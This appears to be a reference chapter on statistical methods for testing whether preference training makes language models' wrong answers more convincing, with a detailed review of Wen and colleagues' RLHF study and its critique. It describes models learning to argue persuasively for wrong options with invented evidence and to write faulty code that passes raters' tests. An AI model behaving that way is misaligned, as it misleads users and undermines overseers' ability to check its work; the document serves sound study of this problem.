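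Which wrong answers raters miss depends on how hard the answers are to check. Difficulty levels based only on how hard questions are to answer can therefore leave the whole mix effect in place. Suppose a test has 100 anagrams and 100 questions about cities, all equally hard to answer. The cells show how many wrong answers raters approved.

| Invented test | Before-model | After-model |
| --- | --- | --- |
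| Anagrams | 6/60 = 10% | 1/10 = 10% |
| Cities | 30/60 = 50% | 15/30 = 50% |
| All wrong answers | 36/120 = 30% | 16/40 = 40% |

If difficulty means how hard a question is to answer, all 200 questions fall in one level, and the approval rate for wrong answers at that level rises by 10 points. The rate rises even though no error has become more convincing, because training fixed more errors on the anagrams than on the other questions. Raters catch nearly every error on the anagrams, so the errors that remain are more often ones they miss.

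It is safer to measure how hard answers are to check than how hard questions are to answer. Levels based on the difficulty of answering would work if they captured exactly how likely each of the two models was to get each question wrong, because hard-to-check errors would then make up the same share of both models' errors at any one level. No general measure of difficulty is that exact.

### The same problem in medical tests

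Doctors call this dependence on the mix of cases the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein. Many diseases range from barely present to severe, and tests misclassify borderline cases most often. A pregnancy test, for example, would seem to work better at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where some women are only just pregnant.

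A rater resembles such a test. A wrong answer corresponds to a disease, and approving it corresponds to missing the disease.

*Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) gives a large example. Pathologists used a microscope to look for the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in stomach tissue from patients in Portugal and Mozambique, and a DNA test served as the answer key. The pathologists found 100 of 104 infections in the Portuguese patients (96%) but only 63 of 95 in the Mozambican patients (66%), probably because the Mozambican infections were lighter. Among infections both methods detected, 21% were mild in Mozambique and 5% in Portugal.

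This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The pathologists graded severity with the same microscope they used to detect infections, so the 36 infections they missed have no grade. A study of raters would have the same gap if it used the raters' own verdicts to decide which errors were hard to check.

Researchers who study raters would do better to fix the difficulty levels before they collect verdicts. In *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992), doctors likewise recorded each patient's symptoms and estimated the chance of a urinary infection before anyone ran a dipstick test. The dipstick then detected 92% of infections among patients with an estimated chance above 50%, and 56% among the rest.

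### Measures of difficulty

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues used a difficulty scale based on human expectations of failure, which don't depend on any model. But the scale poorly separates some questions of the same kind. For example, all three of their sample questions about cities score above 91 out of 100, including one about the largest city within 27 km of Toronto. The researchers also advise caution in interpreting small differences. Most importantly, the scale measures how hard questions are to answer. Researchers could instead ask people how likely they would be to notice a wrong answer, though people may not predict this well.

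Other models' pass rates are easy to collect and fairly precise, because a computer can gather thousands of answers. Averaging over many models, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues did, also keeps one model's unusual weaknesses from determining the difficulty levels. The average should leave out the two models being compared and preferably their close relatives. However, pass rates measure how hard a question is for models to answer, which may differ from how hard the answer is for people to check.

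Models' own ratings are a poor measure of a problem's difficulty. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) had language models rate the difficulty of 60 graduate economics problems and, separately, solve them. The correlation between rating and accuracy was only −0.185. Models recognised the hardest problems, but their accuracy was near 67% in each of the two quarters of problems they rated easiest.

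The time experts need is an easily interpreted measure of difficulty, and researchers can time them on checking answers as well as on producing them. Suppose an expert takes two minutes to find the error in one answer and fifteen to find the error in another. If raters have three minutes per answer, they will probably miss the second error much more often. The main drawbacks are that experts are expensive and that researchers must decide how to count those who give up. Leaving them out makes the hardest questions look easier than they are.

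Item response models estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of the people or models who answer them at the same time. The simplest is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question in place of one of the two competing answers. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%.

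When everyone answers every question, the Rasch model ranks questions in the same order as plain pass rates. It is useful when different people answer different questions. If 60% of strong solvers answer one question correctly and 60% of weak solvers answer another correctly, the pass rates are equal, but the model correctly rates the first question as harder.

The same formula can describe how raters check answers, with ability as the rater's skill at catching errors and difficulty as how well the error is hidden. This helps separate wrong answers approved because the rater was lenient from those approved because the error was subtle, which is useful because raters rarely judge every answer. But the model uses a single scale for all questions, so it poorly describes a rater who is good at chemistry and bad at history.

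The most direct measure of how hard a question is to check is the share of wrong answers to it that raters approve. Researchers collect a few wrong answers to every question from the same outside writers and have a separate group of raters judge them. Using the same writers throughout matters because some models' errors are far more convincing than others'. For easy questions, researchers may have to ask the writers for deliberately wrong answers, which may not resemble natural mistakes.

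This measure needs a lot of verdicts. Suppose raters approve 20% of errors on some questions and 60% on others, and researchers sort the questions into these two levels using the verdicts they collect. With five independent verdicts per question, they would put about one question in six in the wrong level. With fifteen, they would misplace about one in twenty, but 1,000 questions would require 15,000 verdicts. Example A involved only 900 wrong answers. Researchers can save some effort by measuring only the questions that at least one of the two models got wrong.

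### Why the two models must not define the levels

If a question counts as easy whenever the before-model answered it correctly, the easy level contains none of that model's errors, so there is no false-positive rate before training to compare with the rate after it.

Chance also distorts the results when researchers measure difficulty by whether the model answered correctly before training. Suppose a model answers 1,000 equally hard questions correctly half the time, both before and after a training run that changed nothing. Before training, it gets about 500 right, and researchers label those easy and the rest hard. After training, it gets about half of each group wrong. The labels alone make its error rate appear to rise from 0% to 50% on "easy" questions and fall from 100% to 50% on "hard" ones.

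Defining easy questions by the after-model's answers has the reverse effect and also lets training change the difficulty levels themselves. Akimitsu's experiment shows how a treatment can change a subtler measure of difficulty too. Adding an irrelevant passage to a problem lowered models' accuracy by 12 percentage points, but the models rated the altered problems about 0.2 points easier on a ten-point scale. Although the drop in rated difficulty was only marginally significant, Akimitsu used only the ratings of the unaltered problems, because a rating that the treatment can change might absorb part of the effect under study.

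Researchers could set the difficulty levels using only a separate batch of answers from the model before preference training. This prevents chance failures from distorting the comparison. The easiest level would still contain very few of that model's errors, so using a panel of other models or raters to set the levels works better.

### How many levels?

A few levels are enough if the measure of checking difficulty is accurate. In 1968, William Cochran calculated how much bias is removed by splitting a normally distributed variable into equal groups, assuming the outcome rises linearly with that variable. Two groups remove about 64% of the bias, three remove 79%, and five remove 90%. Adding more levels removes little additional bias and leaves fewer errors in each level.

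Measuring difficulty inaccurately does much more damage than using too few levels. In the earlier case, raters approve 20% of easy errors and 60% of hard ones both before and after training, while the hard share of the errors rises from 50% to 80%. The pooled rate rises by 12 points, all of it a mix effect. The table shows how much of this rise remains in the equally weighted standardised rate if researchers put some questions in the wrong level at random.

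| Questions in the wrong level | Rise in the standardised rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0 points |
| 1 in 10 | 5.6 points |
| 1 in 5 | 8.8 points |
| 1 in 2 (no better than chance) | 12 points |

If one question in ten is assigned to the wrong difficulty level, standardising by difficulty leaves nearly half of the mix effect in place. Training removed most of the truly easy errors, so hard questions mislabelled as easy make up a much larger share of the errors in the "easy" level afterwards. Adding levels doesn't fix this. A study that standardises by a rough measure of difficulty may therefore still report a rise in approval that comes mostly from the mix.

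### A mix effect inside a level

Questions within a difficulty level differ from each other, even when the sorting is perfect. Suppose the model makes 300 errors on easy questions before preference training. Training fixes 240 of them, leaves 60 wrong, and introduces no new errors on easy questions.

| Easy questions | Approved before training | Approved after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 240 fixed by training | 36/240 = 15% | – |
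| 60 still wrong | 24/60 = 40% | 18/60 = 30% |
| All easy errors | 60/300 = 20% | 18/60 = 30% |

The approval rate for wrong answers at this level rose from 20% to 30%, even though approval fell from 40% to 30% on the 60 questions that stayed wrong. The overall rate rose because training removed the errors that raters caught most often, just as in the pooled data. A researcher who had carefully stratified the data would therefore wrongly conclude that errors on easy questions had become more convincing.

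Splitting the level again would help if the researcher could tell the two kinds of question apart beforehand. The finest possible split makes each question its own level, so the researcher compares the two models' wrong answers to the same question.

### Comparing the same questions

Only the questions that both models answered incorrectly allow this comparison. They are one of four groups formed by sorting questions by which of the two models answered correctly. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) used this classification in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* to study what models lose in later training.

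*Synthesis by Design* (2025) provides enough figures to calculate the shares of all four groups for one model, though it covers fine-tuning on mathematical solutions, not preference training. Qwen-2-7B's accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 46.2% to 39.7%, and 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong. The shares of the other three groups follow by subtraction.

| Group | Before-model | After-model | Share of problems |
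| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 51.2% |
| Fixed | Wrong | Right | 2.6% |
| Newly broken | Right | Wrong | 9.1% |
| Both right | Right | Right | 37.1% |

Researchers need the results for each question to calculate these shares. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because corrected answers and newly wrong ones cancel out, as *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) also explains. With the same two accuracy figures, the both-wrong set could have contained anywhere from 14% to 54% of the problems.

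The groups also give an exact formula for the change in the pooled rate. Let B and B′ be the false-positive rates on the both-wrong set before and after training. Let X be the rate for the answers that training later fixed, and x their share of the before-model's errors. Let N be the rate for newly broken answers, and n their share of the after-model's errors. Then:

change in pooled rate = (B′ − B) + n × (N − B′) − x × (X − B)

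The first term compares approval on the same questions before and after training. The second and third terms are the effects of errors that entered the pool and errors that left it. For the 300 easy errors above, the change is (30 − 40) + 0 − 0.8 × (15 − 40) = +10 points. The formula doesn't require a measure of difficulty, and it works equally well for one difficulty level or a whole test.

Further training can remove errors in some subjects and introduce them in quite different ones. Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models before and after various kinds of further training. Training models to follow instructions fixed many mathematics errors, while the losses were largest in culture and general knowledge. Raters may well find these subjects easier or harder to check than mathematics.

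Researchers analyse the both-wrong set by comparing the two verdicts on each question. Suppose that, of the 60 easy questions that stayed wrong, raters approved both answers to 12, only the before-model's answer to 12, only the after-model's answer to 6, and neither answer to 30. The verdict changed on only 18 questions. Approval falls by (12 − 6)/60 = 10 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. If the verdicts came from two unrelated sets of 60 questions, the margin would be about 17 points. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio, with each question as its own level, reduces to 6/12 = 0.5.

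### Principal stratification

Statisticians developed the same four groups for clinical trials. In *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, Frangakis and Rubin (2002) proposed grouping people into "principal strata" by what would happen to them under each of two treatments. A patient's stratum doesn't depend on which treatment the patient gets, so researchers can use it like an existing trait, such as age.

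Rubin's *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* (2006) illustrates the method with an invented drug trial. The outcome is patients' quality of life after two years, which exists only for those still alive.

| Patients who would | Share | Quality of life if treated | Quality of life if untreated | Corresponding questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survive either way | 20% | 900 | 700 | Both wrong |
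| Survive only if treated | 40% | 600 | – | Newly broken |
| Survive only if untreated | 20% | – | 800 | Fixed |
| Die either way | 20% | – | – | Both right |

In the last column, surviving corresponds to getting a question wrong because quality of life can be measured only in people who survive, just as a rater can approve an error only when the answer is wrong.

In a large trial, the treated survivors would average 700 and the untreated survivors 750, so the drug would seem to lower quality of life. But it raises quality of life by 200 points for the only patients who would survive with or without it. The formula for the pooled rate gives the same 50-point drop between the two averages: 200 + 2/3 × (600 − 900) − 1/2 × (800 − 700) = −50.

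Nobody could draw up this table in a real trial, because each patient gets only one treatment. A panel discussion in *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials* addressed this problem, using the example of a vaccine's effect on the amount of HIV in people who would become infected whether or not they were vaccinated. Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected, "You have no idea who those individuals are." Devan Mehrotra defended the approach, which his team had used for the main analysis of a vaccine trial.

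Medical researchers usually need an assumption to identify the patients who would survive with or without treatment. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* assumes that the treatment never causes a death that would not otherwise have happened, so everyone who survives without treatment belongs to this group. The equivalent for language models would be that training never corrects a wrong answer, which is false even for the Qwen model above, whose accuracy fell. But researchers don't need the assumption here, because they can run both models on every question.

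### What matching costs

The both-wrong set can be small, and it over-represents hard questions. In example A, half the test questions are easy, but the both-wrong set can contain at most 60 easy questions and 240 hard ones, because the after-model gets only that many of each wrong. Researchers can reweight the set to match the test's mix of easy and hard questions, but this makes the results somewhat less precise.

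A result for the both-wrong set also may not apply elsewhere. In Akimitsu's experiment, the irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.6 points across all rated pairs of a model and a problem, and by 17.1 points after excluding pairs in which the model never solved the unaltered problem. Akimitsu used the full sample for the main result and the smaller one to answer a narrower question. The both-wrong set should likewise be used to answer a narrower question.

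A more serious limitation is that the both-wrong set excludes newly broken answers, which were correct before training and wrong after it. If preference training taught a model to replace some correct answers with more appealing wrong ones, a comparison on this set would miss it entirely, though this is one of the failures people worry about most. In the Qwen example, newly broken answers made up 15% of the errors after training.

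Researchers should also check that answers marked wrong only after training are really wrong. Harmon and colleagues found that some models, after training on code, gave a number when the question asked for an option's letter. The scoring program could mark such an answer wrong even if the number was right, and a rater's approval of it would then be miscounted as approval of a wrong answer.

#### Chance in the four groups

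Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) describes questions whose answers repeatedly switched between right and wrong during training. On average, models answered up to 25% of the questions in a test correctly at some point but wrongly at the end.

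Some of this movement is luck. Harmon and colleagues point out that if two models guess at random on yes-or-no questions, a quarter of the questions will go from right to wrong. They estimate the share of questions that luck moves in this direction from the number of options k and the two accuracies, a before training and a′ after:

share broken by luck = (1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − a′)

For example, if accuracy on two-option questions rises from 60% to 70%, luck would change 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the answers from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right. The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses evenly among the options, and that its guesses before and after training are unrelated. It gives only totals, so it can't identify which questions changed groups by luck.

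Luck doesn't bias the comparison on the both-wrong set if researchers sample the two models' answers independently. A question with a 50% chance of a wrong answer before training and a 30% chance after enters the set 15% of the time. Each time, it contributes one wrong answer from each model, so it has the same weight for both. Luck does make the set smaller, and it puts many questions that training hardly affected into the fixed and newly broken groups.

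### Several answers per question

Researchers can reduce these problems by sampling several answers to each question from each model. A question then qualifies if both models give at least one wrong answer. The table applies this to example A, assuming that all questions at the same difficulty level have the same chance of a wrong answer. Before training, that chance is 60% at both levels. After training, it is 12% for easy questions and 48% for hard ones.

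| Answers from each model | Easy questions that qualify | Hard questions that qualify | Hard share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 36 | 144 | 80% |
| 5 | 234 | 476 | 67% |
| 10 | 361 | 499 | 58% |

With five answers, the set is almost four times as large and leans less towards hard questions. Real gains would be smaller, because each level includes some questions that a model always gets right.

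The extra answers add little work, since a program can check them against the key. Raters still need to judge only one wrong answer per model for each question. Researchers should choose that answer at random, to avoid favouring unusually good or bad errors, and give the two models' answers to different raters.

Repetition also separates lasting failures from slips. A model with a 50% chance of solving a problem fails ten independent tries in a row less than once in a thousand. In Akimitsu's data, about 20% of pairings of a model with an unaltered problem had no correct answer in ten tries. Akimitsu set the models to choose the most likely words, which should remove most randomness, but their final answers still changed 0.6 to 0.7 times on average over five tries.

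If every question has equal weight, a wrong answer that a model gives once in fifty tries counts as much as one it gives every time, although users will rarely see the rare one. Researchers who care about typical errors can weight each question by how often it produces a wrong answer, as long as they use the same weights for both models.

Sampling several answers per question from the before-model also lets researchers study some newly broken questions. If the before-model was usually right but occasionally wrong, raters can compare its wrong answer with the after-model's. For questions it never got wrong, researchers can compare the after-model's wrong answer with outside writers' wrong answers to the same question, which tests whether the model's answer is more convincing than an ordinary mistake.

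## Does the best-known finding survive the objection?

Wen and colleagues' finding survives the objection that training changed the mix of errors. They calculated their false-positive rates only on questions that both models answered wrongly, so training couldn't give hard questions more weight in one rate than in the other. But their estimates are not precise enough to justify the decimal places published, and critics dispute whether the training resembled ordinary RLHF.

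### The tasks and the reward signals

The study, which Wen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, covers reading comprehension and programming. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Wen and colleagues kept two of each question's four original options, the correct one and the wrong one that got the most votes from human readers. The model had to choose one and write an argument for it.

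The programming problems came from the APPS benchmark. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, of which there were 34 on average.

Both before-models were small open models with 7 billion parameters that had already had some supervised training. LLaMA-2-7B had learned to imitate 531 example answers with arguments, and Deepseek-Coder-7B had learned to imitate 2,148 reference programs. Wen and colleagues then trained them with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and one of these rewards:

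- For reading, a task-specific reward model imitated people's judgements of answers and arguments about QuALITY passages.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' replies.
- For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest of the problem's tests.

The programming reward imitates how people check code. In a pilot study, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Passing the two simplest benchmark tests correlated at 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two raters (0.63). True correctness had a lower correlation with the verdicts (0.49). Training therefore rewarded the model for passing the kind of check that raters rely on, whether or not the program worked.

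### What the raters did and found

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and 20 students for the programming task. After a practice round of ten answers each, they kept 35 of the first group and 10 of the second. Some of the people they dropped had agreed blindly with the model's arguments, so the remaining raters were probably harder to fool than the original group.

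Raters on the reading task saw the passage, the question, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes. Raters on the programming task had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Raters gave their confidence that the answer was correct as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval, so 50%, or "unsure", counted as a rejection.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
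| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in approval of all answers | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate on all answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate on the both-wrong set | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely moved. With the general reward, for example, it fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4.

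On the reading task, a rater guessing at random would approve half of the wrong answers. The actual raters approved slightly fewer than half before the model's preference training and clearly more than half after it. Raters on both tasks put in at least as much effort after training. Reading raters used their full three minutes for both models, and programming raters spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

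The raters' comments help explain the change. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. One began by defending option A and ended by defending option B. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more relevant. One rater cited made-up economic statistics as a reason for agreeing. In programming, the model's faulty programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote before training, but could pass all three to five tests afterward. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so raters found them harder to read and depended more on testing.

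### Why a changed error mix can't explain the rise

On the both-wrong set, the two models have the same error mix. Every other feature of the questions is also the same, including unmeasured ones such as how long it takes to find the relevant sentence in a passage.

The reading task has a further advantage because its questions were cut from four options to two. If both models answered a question wrong, they must have chosen the same option, so only their arguments could differ. With four options, training might have moved the model from an absurd wrong option to a tempting one, which could have raised approval without improving the arguments.

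The programming task lacks this control. Two faulty programs for the same problem can fail in different ways, and a program counts as wrong whether it fails one of 34 tests or all of them. Some of the rise could therefore come from programs that were closer to working. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the before-model's program passed none of the benchmark's tests and the after-model's passed 26.8%. In another, the before-model's program passed 58.3% and the after-model's passed only 26.8%, but the latter passed every test the rater wrote. The second example is a clearer case of a misleading error. Comparing the average share of tests passed by each model's faulty programs would show which pattern was more typical.

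The objection also doesn't apply to overall approval and accuracy, because both include all answers to the same questions. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how small changes in reward can produce large changes in a model's behaviour, cites the 9.4-point rise in approval and the 1.8-point fall in accuracy as evidence of a "performance illusion". That argument doesn't need a false-positive rate, but it can't show whether the extra approval went to wrong answers or to correct ones that raters had previously rejected.

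### How precise are the rates?

According to the study's appendix, Wen and colleagues chose 250 questions for each experiment. They first drew 200 on which the two models were either both right or both wrong, balancing the two cases, and then added 50 on which only one model was right. This implies that each false-positive rate is based on about 100 questions.

The margins below assume exactly 100 questions, one verdict per answer, and independent verdicts.

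| Experiment | Rise in false-positive rate | Approximate 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward | 24.1 points | 11 to 38 points |
| Reading, general reward | 23.5 points | 10 to 37 points |
| Programming | 18.3 points | 5 to 32 points |

All three intervals exclude zero, but they are wide. The actual number of questions must have differed somewhat from 100, since 100 single verdicts can't produce a rate of 65.1%. With 70 questions, the programming interval would run from about 2 to 34 points.

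Comparing answers to the same question probably makes the estimates more precise than this, while differences between raters could make them less precise. Rater differences matter most for programming, where ten people judged 500 programs. Wen and colleagues addressed this concern by comparing each rater's error rate on the two models. The error rate was higher on the after-model for 71% of raters with the task-specific reading reward, 76% with the general one, and 90% in programming. A paired test gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, so the programming result is the weakest. The test included both correct and wrong answers, so it supports the claim about wrong answers less directly than the claim that judging became harder.

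The two reading experiments offer another rough check on precision. Both started from the same before-model, but its false-positive rate was 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other. The two both-wrong sets differed because the after-models were different. Chance could easily produce a gap of nearly 6 points with samples of this size, which is a reason not to read much into the difference between, say, a 24-point and an 18-point rise.

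The results for all answers depend on reweighting, unlike the false-positive rates. Wen and colleagues deliberately undersampled questions that only one model got right, so they gave those questions more weight when calculating accuracy, approval and the raters' error rate. If only one model was right on half of all test questions, for instance, each of the 50 such questions in the sample would count four times as much as each of the other 200, and the effective sample size would be 160 instead of 250.

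### Recovering the pooled rate from published totals

Readers can estimate how the pooled false-positive rate changed, although Wen and colleagues didn't use it to support their claim. The same method works for any study that reports accuracy, approval and the raters' error rate for the same answers.

Let c be the share of answers that are correct, h the share that raters approve, and e the share that raters judge wrongly. Each is the sum of two of the four possible outcomes:

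c = correct and approved + correct and rejected

h = correct and approved + wrong and approved

e = correct and rejected + wrong and approved

Adding e and h and subtracting c cancels everything except "wrong and approved", which appears twice. So:

wrong and approved = (e + h − c) / 2

pooled rate = (e + h − c) / (2 × (1 − c))

The formula reproduces the pooled rates in the invented table of 200 questions at the start of this reference. The before-model had c = 50%, h = 60% and e = 30%, so the formula gives 20% of all answers as wrong and approved. Dividing by the 50% that were wrong gives a pooled rate of 40%. The after-model had c = 70%, h = 75% and e = 25%, so the formula gives 15% of all answers, and dividing by the 30% that were wrong gives a pooled rate of 50%.

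For the general reading reward, e rose by 7.4 points, h rose by 9.4 and c fell by 1.8. The share of answers that were both wrong and approved therefore rose by (7.4 + 9.4 + 1.8)/2 = 9.3 points. Calculating the change in the pooled rate also requires the model's accuracy. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) put it at about 52% before training and 50% after in their critique of the study, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

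If x is the share of all answers that were both wrong and approved before training, the pooled rate went from x/0.48 to (x + 0.093)/0.498. For every value of x that the other figures allow, this is a rise of 16 to 19 percentage points.

The same calculation for the other two experiments needs an assumption about how accuracy changed. Wen and colleagues describe it as barely increasing, so the table uses one accuracy for both before and after training. This is 52% again for the other reading experiment and 35% for programming, which is what Chandna and colleagues measured for the released programming model before RLHF. If accuracy changed by 2 points in either direction, the recovered figures would change by about a point or less, as long as the pooled rate before training was close to the rate on the both-wrong set.

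| Experiment | Rise in the pooled rate (recovered) | Rise on the both-wrong set (published) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward | about 22.5 points | 24.1 points |
| Reading, general reward | 16 to 19 points | 23.5 points |
| Programming | about 22 points | 18.3 points |

The pooled rate would have led to the same conclusion in all three cases. For reading, it would have understated the rise on matched questions. For programming, it would have overstated the rise by about 4 points, as the objection predicts, but that is only a fifth of the total. None of these gaps is large compared with the margins of error, so they are weak evidence about the true size of any mix effect. The gaps also include the newly broken answers, which the both-wrong set leaves out. The recovered figures show that the rise wasn't confined to questions the model had already been getting wrong.

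### Training on true correctness

Reinforcement learning might make wrong answers more convincing regardless of what it rewards, perhaps by making the model write more uniformly or confidently. Wen and colleagues tested this by repeating the training with a perfect reward. The reading model earned it only for choosing the correct option, and the programming model only for passing all of a problem's tests.

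Accuracy rose, while overall approval rose only slightly or fell. The false-positive rate increased much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. This suggests the earlier increases came from what the training rewarded.

The comparison is less conclusive than it sounds, because the raters judged only a random 160 of the original 250 questions. If the same proportion were wrong for both models, about 64 questions would remain for the false-positive rate. The real number was probably lower, since training on correctness fixed some of the model's earlier errors. With 64 questions, the margin of error on a change in the rate is about 17 points, so the sample can't rule out a moderate rise and can only just distinguish a 24-point rise from none.

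The two tasks also seem to have improved for different reasons. In programming, raters became more confident and better calibrated. In reading, the reward did not depend on the quality of the argument, and raters often found the explanations unconvincing and chose "unsure". Because "unsure" counts as a rejection, this lowers the false-positive rate even if raters didn't spot the error. A poorly argued correct answer would lose approval in the same way.

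### Was the training realistic?

Wen and colleagues said their results came from a standard RLHF pipeline, unlike results from experiments that deliberately train models to deceive. Chandna and colleagues examined the study's code and concluded that serious bugs in the training may have caused much of the effect.

The main problem Chandna and colleagues found was missing text. During reading training, the program cut each story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average passage. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86 to 88% as lacking enough information to identify the correct answer. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the argument, so they couldn't check the argument against the story and could reward only how plausible it sounded. With so much of the story missing, the model being trained could do little to raise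 its reward except argue better for a guess.

The programming experiment had milder versions of the same problem. The experiment's code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense code, which raters find harder to read. They would be somewhat surprised if these issues explained most of the programming result.

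#### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues first reran the reading experiment with the general reward roughly as it was. As in the original study, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both the model and the reward model the full story, replacing LLaMA-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B to handle the longer inputs. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

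This is good evidence that the original model failed to become more accurate because it lacked the text. The evidence is less clear on reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without improving what the reward is supposed to measure. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text. But when they removed the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and didn't fall as it had in the original setup. They count it as reward hacking only if the reward rises while accuracy falls, so the hacking was still absent, and the new model or the new instructions must have contributed to its disappearance.

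That definition also doesn't cover what the human study measured. A model can become more accurate overall and still write more convincing arguments when it is wrong. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so how the corrected training affects the false-positive rate is unknown. They argue that a model must learn to exploit its reward model before it can mislead people, which would make a large rise in that rate less likely.

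Anyone who repeats the human study with the corrected training will have to consider the error mix more carefully than a reader of the original results. When accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, the share of wrong answers falls from 51% to 28%. At least 45% of the original errors must therefore disappear, which could produce a large mix effect.

#### The original authors' reply

Wen and colleagues told their critics that the flaws in the reward models were an intrinsic part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check a long article to verify every answer, and that a reward model that doesn't see the article simulates this weak supervision. They also noted that popular training software often shortens inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They stood by the word "unintended" because they had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded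 it for doing so, but they accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

The reply is more convincing about whether the training was intended to mislead than about whether it was typical. A hackable reward isn't the same as an instruction to mislead, and real reward models have flaws. But a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a document would normally let it read the document. Chandna and colleagues also point out that the original paper doesn't mention that the stories were shortened or that the reward models were missing text, so readers couldn't take either into account.

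This dispute is about what caused the rise and how far it applies to other models. It doesn't affect the comparison between matched answers. The raters had the full passage, even though the reward models didn't, and on the same questions they approved more of the model's wrong answers after training than before. The study therefore still supports the claim that these training runs made errors more convincing, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that RLHF usually has an effect of this size.

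#### A model that nearly always answered "B"

Chandna and colleagues also found that the released reading model, before any RLHF, chose option B 88.5% of the time. The models they trained from it with the original setup chose a single letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

This habit may explain why the pooled and matched results are so similar, though this is an inference that neither team tested. Suppose A is the correct option half of the time and the model picks B 88.5% of the time regardless of the question. It then gets 88.5% of the questions with answer A wrong, but only 11.5% of those with answer B. As long as the position of the correct option is unrelated to difficulty, the model gets easy and hard questions wrong equally often. The same is true of an after-model that always gives one letter. Both models' errors would then contain the same mix of easy and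 hard questions as the test itself, so there would be almost no mix effect to remove.

An accuracy of about 52% on questions with two options fits this explanation, since it is barely better than guessing. The inference depends on whether the answers people rated came from a model with the same tendency. If the inference is right, the reading experiments avoided a mix effect partly because the models were so poor at the task, and a mix effect could still distort a pooled comparison of more capable models.

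### Related experiments

Several later studies support parts of the finding without repeating the comparison of human verdicts on wrong answers before and after training.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closest in design, because it compares a model before and after RLHF. After training, more than 80% of the responses received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a test based on online shopping, the model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language measured: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and true statements that give a false impression. These rates cover all responses, so the objection doesn't apply to them. Satisfaction and misleading language rose together, but we can't tell from these rates whether people would have caught the problems if asked to check.

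*RLHS* (2025) studied how people's satisfaction with a model changes when they learn the consequences of relying on it. Participants consulted an AI system about a purchase, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction. They rated it again after learning more about how the decision had turned out. Satisfaction with the model trained by ordinary RLHF fell sharply at the second rating. The comparison model, trained on feedback that took later consequences into account, was rated slightly lower than the RLHF model at first but significantly higher the second time. This supports the idea that immediate approval is a poor target for training. However, the study compares two training methods, so it can't show how much either one changed the model's errors.

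*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared ordinary models with versions given extra training to persuade people on political issues, and also tested different instructions. The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make their factual claims less accurate. Preference training doesn't usually aim at persuasion so directly, so the study is better evidence of what optimising for people's reactions can do than of what RLHF normally does.

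The most recent of these experiments, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), doesn't compare models before and after training, but its design avoids the selection problem. The researchers told AI assistants which answers to argue for, including false ones, so the model's own ability didn't determine which questions came with a wrong argument. The assistants persuaded participants of false answers, and the researchers found no evidence that they were more persuasive when they argued for true ones. A before-and-after study could likewise have both models defend the wrong option on every question. Both models' wrong answers would then cover the same mix of easy and hard questions, although arguments written on instruction might differ from the ones a model writes when it makes a real mistake.
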